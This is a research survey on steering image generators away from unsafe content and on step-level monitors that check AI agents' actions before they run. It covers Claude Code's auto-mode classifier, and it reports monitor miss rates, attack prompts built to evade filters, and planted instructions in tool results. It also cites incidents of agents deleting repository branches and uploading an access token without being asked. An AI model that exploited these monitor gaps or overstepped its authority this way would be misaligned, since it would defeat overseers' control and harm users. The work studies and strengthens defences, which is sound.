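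Ordinary guidance has similar timing effects. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) shows a picture in which strong early guidance turned an ambiguous dark patch into a fifth cup. With weaker early guidance, the patch faded and the picture had four cups. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that strong guidance makes different pictures more alike, in overall composition if it is applied early and in detail if it is applied late. It recommends making guidance strongest in the middle steps.

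### Correcting only the unsafe region

*Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limits the correction to the parts of the picture where a detector finds nudity. The detector uses the generator's own attention layers, which link words to regions of the picture. The phrase "nude person" worked poorly because it also highlighted the background and an unclothed cat, so the researchers trained an artificial word on eight pictures, five unsafe and three safe. The correction is stronger where the detector is more confident and where the unsafe region is larger. This precision allows a warm-up of only five steps.

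An automatic classifier checked four pictures for each of 931 sexual prompts from I2P. It found 1,070 exposed body parts without steering, 207 with SLD's strong setting and 86 with DAG. DAG also changed pictures made from harmless captions less than strong SLD did, with an FID between steered and unsteered pictures of 23.7 compared with 41.1. A score for how well these harmless pictures match their prompts was 0.70 without steering, 0.72 with DAG and 0.64 with strong SLD. One competing method, which retrains the generator, left no detections but reduced this score to 0.42.

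DAG can correct only what its detector finds. In the comparison by Li, Wu and colleagues described earlier, its recall with Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 49%, but was about 68% for nudity and 31% for violence. Some of the missed prompts may have produced safe pictures anyway.

Timing also limits DAG. Its developers found that some prompts seem to trigger a memorised unsafe picture that is settled in fewer than five steps, so guidance has little effect by the time the warm-up ends.

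### Correcting only as much as necessary

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, use the generator's predictions to decide whether to intervene and by how much. Their method (CRG) compares how far the prompted prediction is from the unprompted and unsafe ones:

concept score = ‖p − n‖² − ‖p − u‖²

The score is positive when p is closer to u than to n. The full method also adds weighted scores from earlier steps, so it can respond to a concept even if the current step is ambiguous.

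Suppose a prediction has only two numbers, with n = (0, 0), u = (1, 0) and p = (0.8, 0.5). The score is 0.89 − 0.29 = 0.60. If the threshold is 0, CRG moves p to (0.5, 0.5), where the score is 0. This is the smallest change that meets the threshold, and it doesn't change the second number because u and n have the same value there. If the score is already at or below the threshold, CRG changes nothing. In practice, the researchers multiply the correction by a factor above 1 because this removes unsafe content more reliably.

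The table shows how often three sets of attack prompts produced nudity with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last two columns are for harmless captions. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match their captions (higher is better), and the FID measures how much they differ from the unsteered pictures.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | 31.10 | – |
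| SLD, maximum | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% | 29.31 | 62.59 |
| Fixed negative prompt | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 30.49 | 51.74 |
| CRG | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 30.85 | 36.05 |

SLD did much worse here than on I2P, probably because these prompts were designed to get past safety measures. CRG left less nudity than the fixed negative prompt while changing harmless pictures less. But its FID of 36 suggests it still changed many of them, since the FID would be 0 if every picture had stayed the same. Violence was harder to remove. On three sets of attack prompts, the share of violent pictures fell from 96–99% to 25–30%.

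CRG needs a written description of the unwanted content, and its score measures how closely a picture matches that description, not whether the picture is harmful. CRG also only pushes the picture away from the unsafe concept, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) adds a push towards a safe alternative. It divides each broad concept into narrower families with their own alternatives, because a single replacement would make the corrected pictures too similar to one another.

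### Blocking unsafe information in transformers

Newer generators such as FLUX process text and image patches together in a transformer. Yang, Li and colleagues based a method called UVR on their analysis of attention in these models, described earlier. They first record the internal representations of unsafe patches from two example pictures. During generation, UVR looks for similar patches in the new picture and replaces almost all of their information with noise in the early steps. The remaining steps then fill in those patches to match their surroundings.

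On 854 sexual prompts from I2P, the number of unsafe pictures from FLUX.1-dev fell from 207 to 40. On 1,039 attack prompts, the number fell from 449 to 97. For harmless captions, the CLIP score (31.31 before, 31.32 after) and the FID (76.82 before, 76.76 after) hardly changed. SLD did almost as well on the I2P prompts, with 46 unsafe pictures, but left 220 on the attack prompts.

Yang and colleagues also tested UVR with noise added at every step instead of only early on. The table gives the share of pictures that still contained the unwanted content.

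| Content | No steering | Early steps only | All steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nudity | 43.2% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Blood | 68% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| Weapons | 72% | 40% | 35.5% |
| Pikachu (a copyrighted character) | 100% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Correcting the image at every step, instead of only the early ones, removed far more nudity and blood. The CLIP score fell by only 0.02 for nudity and 0.06 for blood, though it fell by 0.90 for weapons. Yang and colleagues still prefer to correct only at the early steps, partly because excessive suppression can cause visible flaws that a CLIP score can easily miss. An operator who considers a missed unsafe picture much worse than a flawed one might choose to correct at every step.

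In image editing, the reference picture keeps adding content to the output, so UVR has to intervene for longer. It mainly weakens the influence of the reference and the instruction on the unsafe patches. Unsafe results fell from 175 to 46 with reference pictures made from I2P prompts, and from 402 to 151 with those made from attack prompts. Steering removed a smaller share of unsafe pictures in editing than in text-to-image generation.

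### Learning how strongly to intervene

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to choose the strength of the correction and leave the generator unchanged. Generation takes 50 steps, and every five steps a detector scores an estimate of the noise-free image for unsafe content. The small network uses this score and a summary of the current state to choose a strength between 0 and 1.

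Their correction also avoids SLD's problem with direction. It changes a number only if the prompt and the unsafe concept push that number the same way, and the size of the change is based on the smaller of the two pushes. In the two SLD examples above, it would leave the first number unchanged and correct the second.

The network learns by trial and error. It receives a reward when the unsafe score falls, and penalties for strong corrections and for moving far from the original picture. It receives another reward at the end if the finished picture is safe, attractive and faithful to the prompt.

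With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method cut the share of unsafe pictures from 41% to 21% on I2P prompts, though another table in the paper gives 19%, and from 49% to 17% on attack versions of those prompts. SLD's maximum setting reached 23% and 20%, so the safety improvement over SLD is modest. The quality improvement is clearer, with an FID of 15.8 compared with 18.8 for SLD and 14.4 without steering. The CLIP score was 0.30, compared with 0.29 for SLD and 0.33 without steering.

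Han and Lee also replaced the learned strength with a constant 0.5, which worsened safety and quality, with FID rising to 17.2. They report no other constant, so a better-chosen one might perform closer to the learned strength.

Another experiment shows that the correction works less well when fewer steps remain. The researchers began with a safe prompt, switched to an unsafe one partway through and altered the half-formed picture to make the result more unsafe. With the learned correction, 28% of pictures were unsafe when the switch came after 15 steps, 33% after 25 and 48% after 35. Without any correction, the figures were 60%, 72% and 65%. An attacker with this much access could probably turn the correction off, so the experiment is more useful as a test of timing than of security.

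### Steering compared with stopping

Steering is most useful when an innocent request happens to produce an unsafe picture. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts like "japanese body" for 50 countries. More than 75% of the pictures for "japanese body" contained nudity, compared with an average of 35% across all the countries. Blocking those pictures would have left about three in four requests for "japanese body" without a picture. With the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), only 12% of the pictures for Japan contained nudity, and the user received a picture every time.

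The disadvantage is that steering can change a harmless picture without notifying the user. When Yang and colleagues tested UVR's detector on 1,000 harmless captions, it wrongly found nudity in 6% of the pictures and weapons in 18%. Someone who asks for a historical battle might get soldiers without rifles and assume that the generator had made a mistake. Average quality scores reveal little about such changes, because an altered picture can still look good and match most of its prompt. By contrast, when a detector such as CSTI stops a picture, the user can at least tell that something happened.

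Whether a change is a mistake can also depend on the picture's purpose. For example, a clothed figure is of little use to a nursing student who needs an anatomical drawing. Yang and colleagues warn that UVR should not be the only safeguard for educational, medical, artistic or journalistic pictures.

Steering can also fail after the detector correctly flags a picture. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unsafe pictures. If the system stops every picture the detector catches, 10% of unsafe pictures get through. If it steers them instead and succeeds with 80% of them, 28% get through, and the operator's records may list the failures as corrected. Checking the finished picture is therefore more important with steering than with stopping. Schramowski and colleagues recommend this check for sensitive uses, such as products for children, even with SLD's maximum setting.

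Stopping also saves computation, while steering usually requires more. SLD runs the network three times per step instead of twice. In the tests on FLUX.1-dev, which normally needs only one run per step, SLD increased the time per picture from 19 to 31 seconds. UVR took 21 seconds for safe pictures and 25 for unsafe ones.

Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses SLD to disclose what it suppresses, partly because the same technique could be used for censorship. Users couldn't tell from a general notice whether a particular picture had been changed, but methods such as DAG and CRG already determine at each step whether to intervene. A product could record those interventions, label the corrected pictures, and let users report mistaken corrections.

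## Judging an agent's next action before it runs

An agent's actions take effect while it is still running. Yang (2026) points out in *AgentTrust* that a system can replace a bad token by sampling another, but it can't undo deleting a folder or sending a password to a stranger's server.

Agents are easier to check than text in one respect, because there is a pause before each tool call. The operator can hold the call for half a second, or for a minute while a person reviews it. The check also covers a complete unit, such as a command with all its arguments, whereas a text monitor often has only half a sentence to work with.

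An agent's next action is hard to judge because an action that is harmless by itself can be harmful as part of a sequence. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to the folder. Each step is routine office work, but together they publish a confidential document. Confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment, doesn't solve this. Yang notes that an agent can send out a customer database through a permitted connection without leaving its sandbox.

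### The intervention window

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a report on average pay by department and authorises it to read the personnel records. The agent takes six steps:

1. It reads the records.
2. It calculates the averages.
3. It looks up the email address of an outside consultant.
4. It puts the full records into a draft email to the consultant.
5. It writes a covering note.
6. It sends the email.

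*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes such runs with three landmarks. The signal, s, is the first step at which the risk is visible from what has happened so far. Here it is step 3, because the report doesn't require an outsider's address. The boundary, b, is the step that breaks the rules, which is step 4 if company policy forbids putting personal records in messages to outsiders. The last preventable step, h, is the last at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. Here it is step 6, because the check runs before the email goes out. The *intervention window* extends from s to h.

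Stopping at step 1 would be a mistake, because every legitimate pay report begins the same way. If one such run in 500 ended in a leak, a monitor that stopped all of them at the first read would block 499 legitimate reports to prevent one leak. An alarm after step 6 can alert the company to the leak but can't prevent it, because the consultant already has the records.

The window can be as short as a single step. If an agent deletes a database without any visible preparation, s, b and h all fall on the same command. Where the window opens is also partly a matter of judgment. Someone who sees nothing odd in looking up a consultant's address might put the signal at step 4. Gu and colleagues therefore measure timing from h, which depends on the irreversible action and leaves less room for opinion.

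### Evidence of harm and completion of harm

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines the window differently. It counts an alarm as on time if it comes between the *evidence onset* and the *execution onset*. The evidence onset is the first point at which the agent commits to anything harmful. The *goal onset* comes later, when the agent commits to the attacker's overall harmful goal. The execution onset is the first tool call from then on, which completes that goal.

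In the main example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25 (the evidence onset). It collects the passwords that come back and logs in with them. It does not commit to mailing the stolen data to the attacker until message 67 (the goal onset), and it sends the data at message 68 (the execution onset).

An alarm at message 60 is therefore on time, even though the victims have already lost their passwords. Under the definitions in *StepSafe*, the last preventable step would probably be sending the phishing email, since that already delivers harmful content, so the same alarm would be more than 30 messages late. A timeliness score depends on which harm the researchers had in mind.

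The benchmark contains about 6,200 conversations. In one part, a user spreads a harmful goal over several requests, and the median window is ten messages long. In the other, a tool result contains instructions that the user never gave, and the median window is two messages long. A language model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tool results, so the windows in real runs may differ.

The best monitors judged the agent's actions, with an AUROC of 0.95 on the spread-out goals and 0.99 on the planted instructions. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on the planted instructions, barely better than guessing. This is probably because the harmless runs in this part contain the same planted instructions, which the agent declines to follow. The agent therefore receives nearly the same input in harmful and harmless runs, and only its response differs.

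Monitors with a high AUROC, which does not measure when an alarm comes, did not necessarily time their alarms well. On the spread-out goals, all 17 monitor configurations were poor at placing their first alarm inside the window.

### Continue, ask or stop

StepSafe, the monitor that Gu and colleagues built around their three landmarks, is a language model with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Before each action, it receives the task, the access policy, the earlier steps and the proposed action. It writes some short reasoning, then decides whether the agent should continue, pause for a clarifying question or stop.

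During training, the score for each choice depends on where the step is in the window. The table shows these scores for the pay report.

| Step in the example | Position | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–2: read records, calculate averages | before s | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3: look up the consultant | from s until b | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 4: put the records in a draft | at b | −1 | 0 | +1 |
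| 5: write the covering note | between b and h | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 6: send | at h | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Gu and colleagues replay each recorded run eight times and compare each response only with the other responses to the same step. Suppose four replays reach step 3, and the model continues once, asks twice and stops once. These responses score −1, +1, +1 and +0.5. Each response's training signal is its score minus the average of the other three, which is about −1.83 for continuing, +0.83 for each question and +0.17 for stopping. If training instead scored each run as a whole, missing the leak at step 6 would also count against the correct decision to continue at step 1.

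Most steps in most runs need no intervention, so the researchers give equal total weight to steps that need intervention and steps that don't. When the monitor repeatedly flags the same kind of harmless step, it has to write a rule explaining why that kind of step is acceptable. The researchers keep a rule only if it clears at least half of the false alarms it is tested on and none of the known violations. The rules guide training, but the finished monitor runs without them.

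The stage-dependent scores modestly improved the timing of interventions but hardly changed overall detection. The first stop came exactly at the violating step in 30.7% of unsafe runs, compared with 26.5% under a plain reward for correctly intervening or not intervening.

### StepSafe's results

Gu and colleagues tested StepSafe on 4,033 runs from five benchmarks. Their main measure is Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, here multiplied by 100. A monitor whose alarms don't depend on the input scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100.

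| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs interrupted | J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% | 64.0 |
| StepSafe 8B | 21.7% | 25.2% | 54.4 |
| StepSafe 4B | 27.6% | 20.0% | 53.0 |
| StepGuard 4B | 32.7% | 21.5% | 46.2 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 8.2% | 58.7% | 34.8 |

The smaller StepSafe model scored a J of 53.0, compared with 46.2 for StepGuard, the best earlier open monitor. AgentDoG, an older guard designed for complete runs, missed very little because it flagged most of its inputs. The large commercial models did better than all the open monitors.

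J gives recall and false alarms equal weight no matter how rare unsafe runs are. At these rates, if 1% of runs were unsafe, only about 4% of the smaller StepSafe's alarms would be correct.

A stricter test pairs each unsafe run with a safe run of the same task, so a monitor can't succeed by recognising suspicious tasks. StepSafe classified both runs correctly in 75.5% of 327 pairs. It flagged both in 16.5% and neither in 7.3%.

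In unsafe runs, the smaller version first intervened exactly at h in 29.7% of cases, one action earlier in 29.4%, and earlier still in 19.5%. It intervened too late or never in 21.3%. These timings depend on labels that one language model produced and a second checked. The labels make it possible to identify late flags, which ordinary recall counts as successes. The complete-text version of Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs, but only 24.4% before the harm was done.

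The test runs are very short. According to *AgentDoG2* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, four of the five benchmarks average only about 1.5 to 3 tool calls per run. In runs this short, an alarm one step before the harm may come at the agent's first action, and risk has few steps over which to build up. Gu and colleagues acknowledge the short runs and call for longer ones. A new benchmark in *AgentDoG2* averages 49 tool calls per run, but it tests judgments of completed runs.

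### Predicting the state after the action

StepSafe generates written reasoning about the proposed action. DreamGuard, the monitor by Lin and colleagues, uses a much smaller network to predict the situation after the action and scores that prediction. An embedding model converts the text of the run into lists of numbers, which a recurrent network uses to update a fixed-size summary at every step. Because the summary doesn't grow, each check takes no more computation for a long history than for a short one. The network predicts the next summary from the current one and the proposed action.

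DreamGuard derives two scores from the prediction. One estimates whether the action would itself cause harm. The other, prefix risk, estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. If the first hazardous action is g steps away, the training label for prefix risk is

e^(−(g − 1)/ρ)

where ρ sets how fast the label fades. With ρ = 2, the label is 1 one step before the hazard, 0.61 two steps before and 0.37 three steps before. Beyond a set distance, and throughout safe runs, it is 0.

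The system smooths prefix risk in two ways, with a running average and with an average over recent steps. It then combines these averages with the immediate score. Leaving aside the weights it gives to each, the rule is

combined score = 1 − (1 − immediate) × (1 − running average) × (1 − recent average)

Scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 give about 0.75, so several weak signs can together trigger an alarm. But the two averages come from the same scores, so the formula partly counts the same evidence twice. DreamGuard corrects for this by setting its threshold using the highest combined score that each safe run reaches. It blocks an action if the immediate score is high and holds it if only the combined score is high.

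On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk accumulates over several steps, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and flagged 3.7% of safe ones. It intervened an average of 3.63 steps before the first hazardous action. Both percentages would be consistent with a test of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, in which DreamGuard missed one unsafe run and wrongly flagged one safe run.

Lin and colleagues count any intervention before the hazard as a success, however early. A monitor that stopped every unsafe run at its first step would score perfectly on timing. One of their baselines, GuardAgent, intervened before the hazard in 87.1% of unsafe runs, but it also flagged 66.7% of safe runs. Early alarms are useful only if they fall within the intervention window, and the test doesn't label where that window opens.

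DreamGuard learned its thresholds from SafetyDrift alone, and they did not transfer well to every benchmark. On AgentDojo, it had 76.9% recall and flagged 29.4% of safe runs. It flagged 13.6% of safe runs on Agent Security Bench and 9.8% on ASSE-Security.

Predicting the next state seems to help. False alarms on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 25.4% when the researchers scored the current state instead, and to 73.7% when they removed the recurrent network. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 5 to 20 seconds for two monitors that have a language model reason about each action.

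### The same history with a different action

A monitor can learn a shortcut from its training data, for example that payment tools are dangerous or that any run containing a planted instruction is unsafe. *StepGuard* counters this with groups of related runs. Each group starts from an unsafe run. Two safe versions are identical to it up to the risky step, where the agent declines the action in one and finds a safe way to continue the task in the other. Another run uses the same tools for ordinary, authorised work. The monitor can't use the shared history to tell which action is unsafe, so it has to judge the action itself.

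After initial training, the monitor still flagged too many safe examples as unsafe. Its accuracy was 91.1% on unsafe examples and 69.3% on safe ones. The next stage of training gives more weight to whichever group currently has the lower accuracy, and it changed these figures to 86.4% and 78.4%. On 100 recorded runs that people had checked by hand, the final monitor correctly flagged 88% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 24% of the safe ones.

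When StepGuard guarded live agents against planted instructions, the share of successful attacks fell from 25.1% to 1.2% on AgentDojo and from 21.2% to 9.3% on the harder AgentDyn. On AgentHarm, where the user's own request may be harmful, a score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

*AgentDoG2* adapts StepGuard's data-generation method for its own step monitor, AgentDoG-Step. The monitor must name the source of any risk even when the proposed action is safe. If an agent reads a web page with a planted instruction and ignores it, the correct output is "safe" together with the type of planted instruction. This requirement teaches the monitor to distinguish the presence of a threat from an unsafe response to it. On one benchmark, the requirement raised the F1 score for safe steps from 94.7 to 96.2 after the first stage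 of training.

The report retests several monitors on individual steps. For each monitor, the table shows the lower of two rates: the share of safe actions it passes and the share of unsafe actions it flags. A monitor therefore can't score well by flagging everything or nothing.

| Monitor | TS-Bench-Dojo | TS-Bench-ASB | StepShield |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDoG-Step 4B | 95.9% | 87.9% | 98.2% |
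| StepGuard 4B | 94.9% | 52.4% | 98.2% |
| StepSafe 4B | 86.6% | 20.4% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 87.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.4% | 66.3% | 84.9% |

On TS-Bench-ASB, StepSafe flagged only about one in five unsafe actions, while StepGuard flagged about half. AgentDoG-Step's developers ran this comparison, so independent results could differ. But the gap is large enough to show that StepSafe's lead in its own tests doesn't hold on every set of tasks.

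These rates are per action, so false alarms add up over a run. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of safe actions and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 39% of harmless 49-action runs.

### Action checks in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve every command and file change. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced *auto mode*. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each tool call before it runs and looks for potentially destructive actions, such as mass file deletion. Anthropic says several past incidents motivated the check. One agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to the model taking more initiative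 than the user intended.

The classifier works in two stages. gu-log (2026), a technology blog, gives Anthropic's error rates for the first stage and for the whole system.

| Test | First stage | Whole system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

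The second stage removes about 95% of the wrong blocks, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. More than twice as many overeager actions get through as with the first stage alone. Because there are only 52 examples, the true miss rate for these actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

If errors were independent, a wrong block rate of 0.4% per call would give a session with 100 harmless calls a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer's team that found a block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. That figure includes correct blocks and comes from a single team.

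The alternative to the classifier is a person, who may block far fewer dangerous commands. Hyrax, a site for software developers, describes a test in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more approval requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

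The classifier does not receive the results of tool calls. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* explains that this prevents text in a file or web page from influencing its decision. The restriction can also hide the first sign of risk. If a directory listing shows that a folder contains the only copy of someone's work, a classifier without the listing may not stop the agent from deleting the folder.

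A command can also have effects that its text doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had asked for them. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. The paper's system, CAPER, bases its decision on a report of what a command changes. It blocked the first command because the report showed that a comment had replaced the source code, and the second because the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Both times, CAPER's explanation led the agent to a safe way to finish the task. CAPER observes a command's effects, whereas DreamGuard predicts them, but CAPER's median decision takes 3.2 seconds, more than 100 times as long as a DreamGuard check.

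Unclear permissions cause further errors. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of 253 actions in which the user's instructions barely settled what was allowed. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 forbidden actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones (19.8%). Anthropic's 17% miss rate does not conflict with this result, because it comes from real incidents, which are often more clear-cut.

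Clearer rules can reduce both missed violations and unnecessary interruptions. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested classifiers on 2,643 artificial tool calls and 28 rules, with and without examples of what each rule covers and what it doesn't. The examples raised recall for all 23 models compared and reduced false positives for 21. For Jev 1.14, recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and unnecessary interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions. In a follow-up with 16 newly written scenarios, the examples improved recall for 22 of the 23 models. Beno works for Agent Approve, a company with a commercial interest in such checks.

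## What stopping or correcting an agent does to its work

An agent usually keeps running after one of its actions is blocked. It receives a refusal or a warning and has to finish the task another way, often in an environment it has already changed. The interruption can fix a run that was going wrong, but it can also make an otherwise successful run fail, or leave files, bookings and databases half changed.

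### Rescued and disrupted runs

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare how an agent does on the same tasks with and without interventions. Suppose it fails a share p of its tasks when nothing intervenes. Interventions rescue a share r of those failures and disrupt a share d of the successes. Out of N tasks, the agent gains p × r × N successes and loses (1 − p) × d × N, so

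change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Interventions help if p × r is larger than (1 − p) × d. Collecting the terms with p gives p × (r + d) > d, or

p > d / (r + d)

If interventions disrupt successes at the same rate as they rescue failures, they help only an agent that fails more than half of its tasks. The detector's accuracy matters only through its effect on these two rates.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the failure, rescue and disruption rates on 50 to 100 tasks before using interventions in a product. They ran such a pilot with Qwen-3-8B, a small model, on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The agent failed 89% of the time, and interventions rescued 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes. With these rates, interventions should help if the agent fails more than 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%, of the time, which it did. The expected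 gain in success rate is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. It is positive despite the high disruption rate because the agent had few successes to disrupt.

These estimates are rough. A success rate of 10.7% on 50 tasks fits 16 successes in 150 runs, in which case the disruption rate of 56% comes from 9 of those 16 runs. On the full set of 202 tasks, the agent succeeded 5.8% of the time without interventions and 8.6% with the best of four versions. The pilot's rates correctly implied an improvement but overestimated its size, at about 8 points instead of 2.8. Even the improvement is not quite certain, because its p-value is 0.014 and a correction for testing four versions would require 0.0125.

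### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The interventions came from a critic, a small language model that predicts whether a run will fail. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from the benchmarks HotpotQA and GAIA (a set of assistant tasks that involve web searches and other tools). On tasks outside its training data, its AUROC was 0.94. When it put the probability of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. The researchers tested each response with both calibrated and uncalibrated scores, making four versions.

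The table shows success rates without interventions and with whichever version did best, a choice that favours intervening.

| Agent | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotpotQA and 30 on GAIA. On HotpotQA, every disruption the researchers found came from an intervention in the first two steps of a run where the agent would otherwise have answered correctly almost at once. In one run, Qwen immediately identified the *Roseanne* star who appears in *Scream 2*. The critic objected, the agent started searching, the search triggered another objection, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of HotpotQA questions that MiniMax left unanswered rose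 from 3.3% to 46.1%.

Avoiding early interventions only partly solves the problem. Qwen's success on HotpotQA was 57% without interventions, 51% with unrestricted interventions, and 53% when the system could intervene only after step 5. On ALFWorld, the same restriction removed the benefit of intervening. Success was 4.3% when the system undid actions and 5.8% when it added warnings, no better than without interventions.

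The critic's accuracy made little difference. Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA was 51% with the critic and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random moments. Even a perfect critic that intervened only in runs bound to fail would have raised the three agents' success rates by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised them by 7 to 11 points, but this requires a perfect judge of the results, and an agent that books flights or sends emails can't safely do everything twice.

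Chance inflates both r and d. If taking the better of two uninterrupted runs raises Qwen's success rate from 57% to 68%, about 11% of tasks fail on the first run and succeed on the second, and about as many do the reverse. Running the tasks again would therefore seem to "disrupt" 19% of the successes and "rescue" 26% of the failures. A pilot should include a second run without interventions to measure this effect.

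The paper's pooled counts of rescues and disruptions also conflict with its success rates. For MiniMax, it lists 61 rescues and 62 disruptions across HotpotQA and GAIA, which would have left the success rate almost unchanged. The success rates, which the paper reports separately for each repetition, are better evidence than each agent's values of r and d.

All of these figures measure whether the agent completed its task. A wrong answer to a trivia question harms nobody, and the researchers trained the critic to predict failure, not danger. The study therefore doesn't show that stopping a dangerous action is a mistake. If an agent is about to delete the only copy of a database, blocking it is right even if the task then fails. The study does show that, with some agents, one needless warning can ruin the whole task.

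### A monitor that helped a coding agent

Interventions had a much better effect in *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its monitor, HiSentinel, reads each action a coding agent proposes and allows it, sends it back with a suggested correction, or pauses the run to ask a person for missing information or permission.

HiSentinel is trained on judgments made in hindsight. GPT-5.5 was shown recorded runs in full and labelled points in them by whether an intervention there would have made success more likely. It counted a clumsy action as acceptable if the agent was already recovering from it. Human reviewers rejected about a quarter of the proposed interventions. The researchers then trained a large model that could read what happened next, and used its judgments to train a small model that receives only the task, the earlier steps and the proposed action.

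With the larger HiSentinel, which has 1.7 billion parameters, the agent Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of 50 software tasks, up from 15 without it. HiSentinel rescued eight of the 35 tasks the agent had failed and disrupted one of the 15 it had solved. In the formula, r is therefore 23% and d is 7%, so p, at 70%, is well above the threshold of about 23%. Tokens processed per task rose by about half. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less, going from 30 to 33 tasks.

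With only fifty tasks, the result could be partly due to luck. If rescues and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version that reuses earlier computations, which processed fewer tokens but took about as long. It should have made the same decisions, but small numerical differences changed 13 of 896 decisions on identical inputs, and that run solved 18 tasks instead of 22.

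SWE-PRM, an earlier method that comments after every five steps, rescued one task and disrupted six with the same agent and tasks. Its threshold would be about 93%. Vasudev and colleagues argue that r and d depend mainly on the agent, but here only the interventions differed.

HiSentinel's advantage may come partly from specific advice. In one task, the agent tried to suppress a warning by adding an empty branch of code, which would have had no effect. HiSentinel blocked the edit and explained the problem, and the agent then moved the check to the right place. But detailed feedback doesn't always help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen's success on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The agent's own model had no new evidence about what was wrong, whereas HiSentinel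 had learned from the outcomes of other runs.

The two studies also suggest different rules about timing. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed command-line runs. In half of them, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12, but the first visible failure didn't appear until around step 16. A rule against early interventions may suit questions that an agent can answer at once, but on long coding tasks it could delay corrections until they are too late to help.

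### Disagreement about when to interrupt

People may not agree on the right moment to interrupt an agent either. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three trained annotators read the same 56-action coding run and mark where someone should have interrupted the agent. They worked independently with identical instructions, which described interruptions as the exception. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. All three never marked the same action, and two of them agreed on only six.

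The annotators' agreement was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.047 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The two annotators who agreed most had three actions in common. They also disagreed about what the agent should do at those points, such as pause, reconsider its approach or say what was unclear.

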